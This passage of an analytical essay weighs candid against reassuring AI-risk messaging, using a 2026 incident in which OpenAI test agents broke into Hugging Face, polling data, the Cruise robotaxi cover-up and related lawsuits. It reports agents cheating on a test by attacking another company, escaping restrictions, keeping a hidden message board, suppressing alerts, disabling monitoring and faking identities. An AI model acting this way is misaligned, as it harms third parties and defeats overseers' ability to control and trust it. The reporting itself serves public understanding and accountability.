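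Spillover therefore weakens the commercial case for candour even if reassurance backfires. It also gives candid companies a reason to want rules that bind their competitors, which critics will see as an attempt to hold those competitors back. Candid companies would benefit if disappointed customers moved to the company that had warned them, but customers would first have to believe that the companies differ, and the experiments with Ezal give little sign that they would assume this.

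## Public opinion before and after the AI incidents of 2026

AI has now had a serious incident that can be compared with the oil spill and the reactor accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI that spring and again in the autumn, so public opinion can be compared before and after the incident.

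### How OpenAI told the story

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI was candid in several respects in its announcement. It called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", described its findings as preliminary, admitted that it had loosened the models' safeguards for the test and said it expected such attacks to become more common. It also disclosed its role before Hugging Face had publicly named a culprit, which is close to stealing thunder. But it titled the post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Helen Toner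 (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the title innocuous and the news a bombshell.

One sentence in the post was more reassuring than the facts justified. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which sounds as though the company had caught its own agents during the attack. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI's employees had been unaware of the attack for several days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put the delay at a week.

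The remaining details came out in stages. At a press event on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack and said the company was still investigating. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Toner and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wanted a much fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

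On July 28 OpenAI added seven points to its post. It disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other online services during the attack, and that its models had got into a few more during other tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) noted that Altman was in Washington that week, pressing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the break-in. On August 5 OpenAI first disclosed that the agents had been leaving messages for one another.

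The technical report, which followed on August 26, showed that the trouble had begun in May, when agents got around their restrictions, set up a message board and reached the internet. In early July, OpenAI's staff responded to a related security problem and wiped the board without knowing it existed. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the agents built another within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this that the company had missed several chances to stop the agents. Even so, OpenAI stated in one of its report's headings that it conducted such tests "in a secure environment".

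Each account was worse than the one before, which is also how Met Ed lost its credibility at Three Mile Island. But OpenAI had warned readers that its first findings were incomplete. If the vaccine experiments are a guide, that warning should have softened the later news a little for anyone who remembered it.

Announcing new safeguards also drew attention to their earlier absence. In a separate post, OpenAI said it had begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that he thought, "Oh, so you didn’t have trajectory-level monitoring before." Japanese utilities had feared the same inference when they put off safety improvements before Fukushima.

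OpenAI also gave outside investigators access, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at its offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt was a good choice if OpenAI wanted to convince skeptics, because he had publicly posted a long list of questions for the company in July. The team found that 1,206 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 had joined the attack. It said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the team's conclusions.

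However, Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the review to July 7–13. Most of the warning signs that OpenAI missed came before July 7. The public therefore has to rely mainly on the company for the part of the story that reflects worst on its managers.

### "Warning shot" and "rogue"

In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Fortune (2026) had used the phrase in a headline the day after the July announcement, and safety advocates had long used it for a first escape that does real damage and suggests that worse will follow. Advocates who use the phrase are usually asking somebody to impose controls, whereas OpenAI used it to present its own failure as a lesson for everybody. But OpenAI was also being candid in telling people to expect something worse.

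Critics objected more to the word "rogue". Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies were not admitting they had messed up an experiment. He summed up their message as "it went rogue, so it’s not us to blame, it’s the model". In the same article, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's post a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, who runs security at the software company Box, thought the post let OpenAI show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible. These readers noticed at once that OpenAI was trying to persuade them, which probably reduced the benefit it got from confessing. But they are specialists, and most people never saw the post.

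Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, complains more generally that human responsibility "dissipates" if the public thinks of agents as acting for themselves. He uses the researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" for the way designers, deployers and customers can each blame somebody else.

Much of the framing that critics attributed to OpenAI came from journalists. OpenAI's July post does not contain the word "rogue" and describes the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. Altman's statement began "We had a significant security incident". The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word to the company.

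The critics have a better case when they object to the emphasis on the agents rather than the people running them. In August OpenAI traced the incident to four patterns in the agents' behavior, such as cheating on tests and adopting one another's goals. None of the four describes a manager's decision to loosen the safeguards or to carry on after the first signs of trouble. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, complained to Muncaster that humans had designed the experiment and decided it was safe to keep running. The outside investigators were also studying the agents' behavior rather than the company's.

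Experts disagree about whether the agent went "rogue." Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Scientific American that it had not, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, replied in effect that OpenAI had plainly not asked it to attack another company. He still held developers responsible, saying that those building an AI "have to be able to contain it."

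#### Whom the British public blames

Ordinary people seem to agree with Hobbhahn. After reports of AI systems breaking into other organizations' computers during tests, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible in such cases. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company that the AI had broken into.

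The YouGov poll probably cannot show whether the "rogue" wording moved blame to the model, because YouGov does not seem to have offered the AI itself as an answer. The reported answers, including the 14% who did not know, add up to 99%, so hardly anyone can have blamed the AI. A proper test would give one group a story in which an AI "went rogue" and another group a story in which a company failed to contain it, and would offer both groups the AI as an answer.

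YouGov also asked which rules would help. Among Britons, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage that their AI causes, 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing, 42% wanted independent audits before release, and 24% wanted industry self-regulation and voluntary codes. Few people, then, want regulators to rely on a developer's assurances about its own safety. There are no earlier results for the same questions, so the incident may not be the reason for these views.

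### Polls before and after July 21

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which has asked Americans whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews from March 19 to 23, found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. A second release of the same name, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, put the figures at 53% and 34%. Americans had apparently become no more pessimistic about AI after an unprecedented hacking incident and two months of news about it.

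The difference of two points is too small to mean anything. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar one, the margin for the change between them is

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a modest loss of goodwill is still possible.

A larger problem is that the question does not mention developers. Someone could decide that OpenAI is reckless and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work. The September poll did include a question about trust, and 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% had not so much and 45% had none at all). Another 21% had some trust, and only 3% had a lot.

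There is no way to tell whether the incident caused the 74%, because the trend tables that Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March have no earlier question about trust in AI leaders. The closest question asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share who said no rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026, so Americans were losing confidence in the industry well before the agents reached Hugging Face.

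The same is true of the harm question. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm than good. That figure rose 11 points over the following year without any comparable incident, then stayed roughly level through the summer of 2026, when one happened. Anyone who compared only April 2025 with September 2026 would see a 9-point rise and might well attribute it to the agents.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that trust in AI was falling before the incident. The share of Americans who did not trust AI at all had risen by 9 percentage points since the previous August, to 36%. In early April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 64% answered "not much" or "not at all".

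UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found in September that 57% thought President Trump had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March. This compares opinion before and after the incidents, but it is harder to interpret because it concerns the government rather than AI developers. People's views of how a president handles any issue also tend to follow their views of the president.

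Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in interviews from October 1 to 5, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Both readings came after the incident. The improvement may be a recovery from a drop caused by the break-in, or it may be unrelated. Only a reading from before July 21 could show which explanation is right.

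| What Americans said | Earlier | Later | Did the July 21 disclosure fall in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 19–23, 2026) | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 19–23, 2026) | 53% (published September 30, 2026) | Yes |
| The people leading AI do not represent my interests | 37% (April 2025) | 47% (March 19–23, 2026) | No |
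| I do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (2026, before the incident) | No |
| President Trump has handled AI poorly | 50% (March 2026) | 57% (published September 14, 2026) | Yes |
| I have a favorable view of AI | 42% (September 2026) | 46% (October 1–5, 2026) | No, both came after |

Comparing figures from different pollsters can mislead. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community and 24% supported one. In September, UMass also found 65% opposed, but only 11% in support. UMass let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and about a quarter did, so its lower figure does not mean that support halved over the summer.

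Several other polls from 2026 measure public opinion but can't show how the incident affected it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated its February and March questions in June and July, so most of its second round probably came before OpenAI's announcement. That round will be a useful baseline if Annenberg asks again. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reports that skepticism about AI crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time in a Pew Research Center poll. But the article appeared only a month after the announcement, and large polls often take longer than that to be published, so the poll may have been conducted earlier. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an October AP-NORC finding that 64% hold that view. This is a high figure, but there is none from before July to compare it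 to.

### Why opinion hardly moved

If the flat Quinnipiac result is real, there are at least four ways to explain it.

Trust may already have been so low that it had little room to fall. This explanation fits trust in AI leaders well, since the 45% who have no trust in them cannot lose any. It fits the harm question less well, because before the incident 34% of Americans still expected more good than harm and another 11% gave no opinion, so many people could still have changed their minds. Opinion had also moved 11 points in the previous year, so it was not fixed. The low-trust explanation does predict a shift from "not so much" trust to "none at all", but Quinnipiac would have needed to ask its four-way trust question in March to detect it.

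Perhaps few people noticed the break-in at Hugging Face, which is famous among programmers but obscure to everyone else, and which did not stop anyone's bank card from working. If a quarter of Americans followed the story and one in ten of those changed their answer, the national figure would move by 2.5 points, too small a change for a poll of this size to detect. Quinnipiac introduced its September results with a reference to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so the subject was in the news, but that does not show that many people were aware of it. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking people what they had heard about the incident and checking whether those who knew of it had changed their views more than those who did not. It would be best to question the same individuals before and after, because people who follow AI news differ from other people anyway.

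The known harm that summer was also slight. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and it found no sign of changes to its public models. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its agents had hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. If opinion depends on how much harm an incident does, as it did after Chernobyl, this one should have had almost no effect. An experiment could test this by describing the same escape to everyone and varying only the damage, from a few stolen passwords to a hospital without power. Researchers could also compare opinion after a later incident that hurt many people, though other things would have changed by then too.

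The last possibility is that years of warnings had prepared people. This explanation matters most for backfire because it would mean that candor had worked. People who expect an AI to break out of a laboratory sooner or later have no reason to think worse of AI when one does. The vaccine experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues gave this idea some support.

There is little evidence that the public had absorbed the warnings. Fortune reported that people had often dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Toner called it an "open secret" among AI developers that something of the kind was coming and that nobody knew how to prevent it, which suggests that developers expected it more than the public did. Someone could have believed all the famous public warnings without expecting an AI to steal the answers to a test it was taking.

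Warnings may prepare people for an incident by making them pessimistic in advance, which could explain part of the 11-point rise before March. The low-trust and preparation explanations would then describe the same process at different times. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to know what each person expected before July. If preparation had an effect, people who had predicted an escape should have changed their opinions less than equally distrustful people who had not.

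My ranking would be a poor substitute for such data, but the slight harm and the limited attention seem the most likely causes. The two are related, because newspapers and readers lose interest in a disaster without victims.

### Did the candid developers do better?

No published poll shows whether the public treated candid and reassuring developers differently after the incident. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about named companies before and after July 21.

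The closest available evidence is a CNBC poll of just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, published in mid-August. Interviewers named nine technology leaders and asked respondents whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Altman, 70% did not trust Musk, 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine, at 35%.

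In the poll of young adults, Altman did no worse than Musk and Zuckerberg, even though his company's agents had just broken into another company and theirs had not. The incident may have barely hurt his standing, hurt all three men about equally, or erased a lead he had before it. These possibilities have very different implications for a theory of backfire, and a single poll can't distinguish them. The poll's results also may not hold for the public as a whole.

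Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons have an unfavorable view of AI companies as a group. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

Even with a well-designed poll, it would have been hard to compare public reactions to reassuring and candid developers in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two obvious examples, did not keep to those roles. OpenAI's executives had promised a positive message, but the company described its own failure as a warning to the world. Anthropic spent July advertising hard questions, then disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of the month. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that, during tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos had created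 fake online identities to push malicious code into a public software project, a case that Ahmed recounts. OpenAI's models had also taken unsanctioned actions in those tests, and by then the public had no candid developer with a clean record to prefer.

Many people could not have made the comparison anyway. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), taken on June 18 and 19, 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, so Anthropic's candor did not reach about half of them.

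This also makes changes in trust harder to measure. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people before an incident and another 1,000 after it, and asks them about trust only in companies whose products they know. About 900 people per round would answer about OpenAI and 510 about Anthropic. The margin of error for the change in trust would be up to 4.6 points for OpenAI and 6.1 for Anthropic. For the gap between those two changes, it would be nearly 8 points if the errors were unrelated. The gap in the British vaccine experiment, 0.34 standard deviations, is equivalent to about 13 points on a question that divides people evenly, so a poll of this size could detect a gap that large if everyone had seen the companies' earlier messages. If only one person in five had seen them, the gap would shrink to less than 3 points, which is too small for the poll to detect.

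## How regulators and courts respond to earlier reassurance

Regulators and prosecutors can learn more about a company's honesty than pollsters can, because they can demand its internal records and compare them with its public statements. The best-documented case involving AI is Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled.

### What Cruise knew and what it told people

In July 2023, Cruise promoted the safety of its taxis in a full-page advertisement in The New York Times and several local newspapers, as Dnistran (2023) describes in *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*. Under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers", the advertisement said that 42,795 Americans had been killed in car crashes the year before and pointed out that Cruise's taxis never drove distracted, drowsy or drunk. A former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety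 Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, criticized the advertisement.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. Just before the impact, the sensors that track objects for the car's collision system detected only her raised leg, so the software classified the crash as a side collision. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it tried to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

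Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) released the firm's report in January. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They found that an engineer had posted about the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and that more than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise met any officials that day. The dragging was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA.

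Cruise's executives were more worried about the news coverage, which at first blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman, and their press staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The staff believed this when they wrote it. But the full recording reached Cruise's staff at 6:28 the next morning, and the company kept showing journalists the short video well into that afternoon, which made its reassurance negligent at best.

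Cruise planned to show regulators the full 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. In its meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection made the video freeze or go blank, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

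The California DMV gives a different account of its meeting. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned what happened next from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Cruise sent NHTSA the full recording on the day of the meetings, but the DMV did not receive it until October 13. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services, did not receive it until October 19.

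### Punishment for the crash and for the silence

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, telling NHTSA that it wanted to "rebuild public trust". Cruise cut 24% of its staff that December.

Claims Journal (2024) reports that the CPUC then fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information. Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, describes a larger penalty from NHTSA, and SFist (2024) gives the amount that Cruise paid the injured woman. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports the last penalty.

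| Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Unsafe driving, and misrepresenting safety information |
| Recall of 950 cars, November 2023 | Software that could move a car after a collision |
| $8 million settlement with the woman | Her injuries |
| $112,500 CPUC penalty, June 2024 | Withholding information |
| $1.5 million NHTSA penalty, September 2024 | Failing to report the crash fully |
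| $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |

The three fines for poor disclosure total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the settlement. The suspension probably cost Cruise far more than the fines or the settlement, and it is the only item in the table for which the DMV gave both reasons.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" and blamed Cruise's dealings with regulators. But its assignment excluded the safety of the cars, so it could not assess the DMV's other reason for the suspension. The timing is also inconclusive. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it suspended the permits. It may not have considered the driving alone urgent, or it may have needed time to investigate.

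An earlier accident suggests that Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later, without accusing the company of hiding anything. However, the woman in Cruise's San Francisco crash survived, and a human driver had hit her first, so regulators had more room to be lenient. Full disclosure might have shortened Cruise's suspension even if it wouldn't have prevented it.

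Investigators also disagreed about intent. Quinn Emanuel said the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, although two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Ten months after that report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA had omitted the dragging, even though the agency already had the video.

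Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years, partly because Cruise had eventually investigated itself thoroughly and published the results.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) explained in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) that leaving out essential facts can break its rules even if nobody meant to deceive. A Cruise employee had told a CPUC analyst by phone that the car stopped immediately on impact. The CPUC also objected to a second misleading statement, a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators.

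The DMV's order, the CPUC's ruling and the prosecutors' announcement do not mention the July advertisement. Officials punished Cruise for its account of one accident, so the case is strong evidence about how they respond to reassurance after an incident, but weak evidence about earlier reassurance.

GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, reports that GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise was resuming operations by then, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. The crash was therefore not the whole cause, although the lost year can't have helped Cruise compete. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its San Francisco permits throughout, and the CPUC let it expand in March 2024. Regulators can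 distinguish between companies in the same industry more easily than the public seems to.

### Late disclosure in 2026

In 2026, officials also reacted angrily to late disclosure, even when an AI agent had done little damage. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

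An incident involving Philadelphia's police did even less harm. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to their website on unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The Philadelphia remark is the better evidence, because the police were objecting to the delay, whereas the prime minister may have been objecting to the breach. Criticism of delay can apply to a company that withholds what it knows, as Cruise did when its staff learned of the dragging within hours and did not say so. It can also apply to an honest developer that can't report promptly because it hasn't noticed what its agents are doing. Anthropic's public emphasis on hard questions did not spare it the criticism, though one remark is not enough to tell whether the police would have been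 harsher with another company.

These are conspicuous cases, and nobody has yet tested whether officials generally punish concealment or denial more severely. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases, using one news article for each entry, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They added four kinds of response to an existing list: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. At least one of the four appeared in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database. But the study covers only what journalists reported, so it cannot show whether companies that denied a problem fared worse in court.

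### When a safety claim becomes evidence

A company's reassurance can also give a state a separate reason to sue. A state suing over a dangerous product normally has to show that the product was defective or its maker careless. If the maker advertised the product as safe, the state can also accuse it of deceiving consumers. California's attorney general has to show that the claim was likely to mislead people, but not that any customer relied on it.

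Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

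Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI can also argue that harm to some of them does not make a general claim of safety false. American courts usually treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer would take literally. Claims about a particular safeguard are riskier for a company, just as concrete promises were in the experiments on corporate hypocrisy. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's claims were deceptive.

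The penalty in such a case can depend on how often the company repeated the misleading claim. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

#### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California also has a law written for AI developers, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The largest developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation.

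A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere mistake should therefore be exempt, but a negligent reassurance, like the British government's about beef, might be made in good faith and still be unreasonable.

The wording applies to exaggerated alarm as well as to reassurance. A company might break the same rule if one of its executives invented a risk of extinction to impress investors. The largest developers also cannot avoid trouble by saying nothing, as the airlines did, because SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

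However, the rule is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers would fall outside the rule. The law also gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most of its definitions of such an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a false tip to the police would not count.

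### When a warning becomes evidence

Candid messages carry a legal risk of their own, because a warning can help to prove that the speaker foresaw the harm. A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 shows why. Someone is negligent, in Hand's view, if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < pL

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

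Suppose a developer says publicly that its agents have a 5% chance of causing $200 million of damage to other companies. The expected loss is $10 million, so the developer looks negligent by its own figures if it declined to spend $3 million on monitoring that would have prevented the damage. If it had put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $200,000, and the monitoring would look like a poor investment. The victims would then have to prove that the estimate was unreasonable. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to give a low number or none.

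That advice works only if the company also keeps its worries out of its internal records. Quinn Emanuel could reconstruct what Cruise's staff knew almost minute by minute, and plaintiffs can demand similar records in a lawsuit. A company that warned its engineers but not the public would still have to explain what it foresaw, and also why it didn't tell the public.

Whether a warning protects the company depends partly on who was harmed. A customer who followed a chatbot's medical advice after reading that it was unreliable has a weaker case than one who was never warned. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so no warning to OpenAI's customers could shift responsibility away from OpenAI.

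#### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" had encouraged.

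The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably, but it quotes none of the company's public warnings as evidence. It relies instead on danger signs that OpenAI missed or ignored in the weeks before the attack. So far, the suit is only a partial example of a company's candid warnings being used against it.

Bonta did cite two of OpenAI's own later disclosures in the state's case, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support the state's argument that the danger continues, which matters because Bonta wants a judge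 to order changes. They can't show what OpenAI foresaw in July.

American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs. They usually don't give the same protection to a published account of what went wrong. In aviation, however, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. No equivalent law covers AI incidents, so developers' lawyers have a reason to keep published accounts of them short.

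The state's suit also says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the suit, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. That account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's July post, which said its own security team had discovered the activity. The state contrasts what OpenAI knew with what it promised, and so presents the company as both reckless and dishonest.

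Partial disclosure may have made matters worse. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI may have thought the others too minor to publish, but a reader who had given the company credit for disclosing 27 might now wonder about the rest.

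OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the company's technical reports, outside investigations and stronger safeguards as proof of an "extensive and transparent effort".

The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not directly under SB 53. It is seeking up to $2,500 per violation of the competition law from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. The maximum penalty would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million people who had received a misleading assurance. OpenAI could therefore owe far more for the reassurance than for the failures, as in the Johnson & Johnson case.

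### Which controls came before the July incident

Some of the strongest federal measures of 2026 came before the break-in, so they can't be a response to it. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, which described these measures in October, concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

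Anthropic faced the harshest of these measures despite its reputation for warning people about AI. That reputation may even have contributed, since a company that calls its model dangerous gives officials a reason to restrict it, but the dates alone can't establish this. The dates do show that regulators' trust, like the public's, was limited before July.

California's action is the clearest response to the incident. Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on September 30, and the resulting suit centers on the attack.

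The proposals in Congress are harder to classify. Transformer compared the three main ones in December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so developers would have to prove their claims rather than be trusted. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

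All three proposals were before Congress after the break-in became public, but they may not be responses to it. Trahan's bill revises an earlier version, and lawmakers also had the warnings, the June controls and the other incidents to consider. The provision that most closely fits the break-in is in the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face. If courts read that as liability without proof of carelessness, victims would no longer have to show that a developer foresaw the harm, and publishing candid warnings would carry less legal risk.
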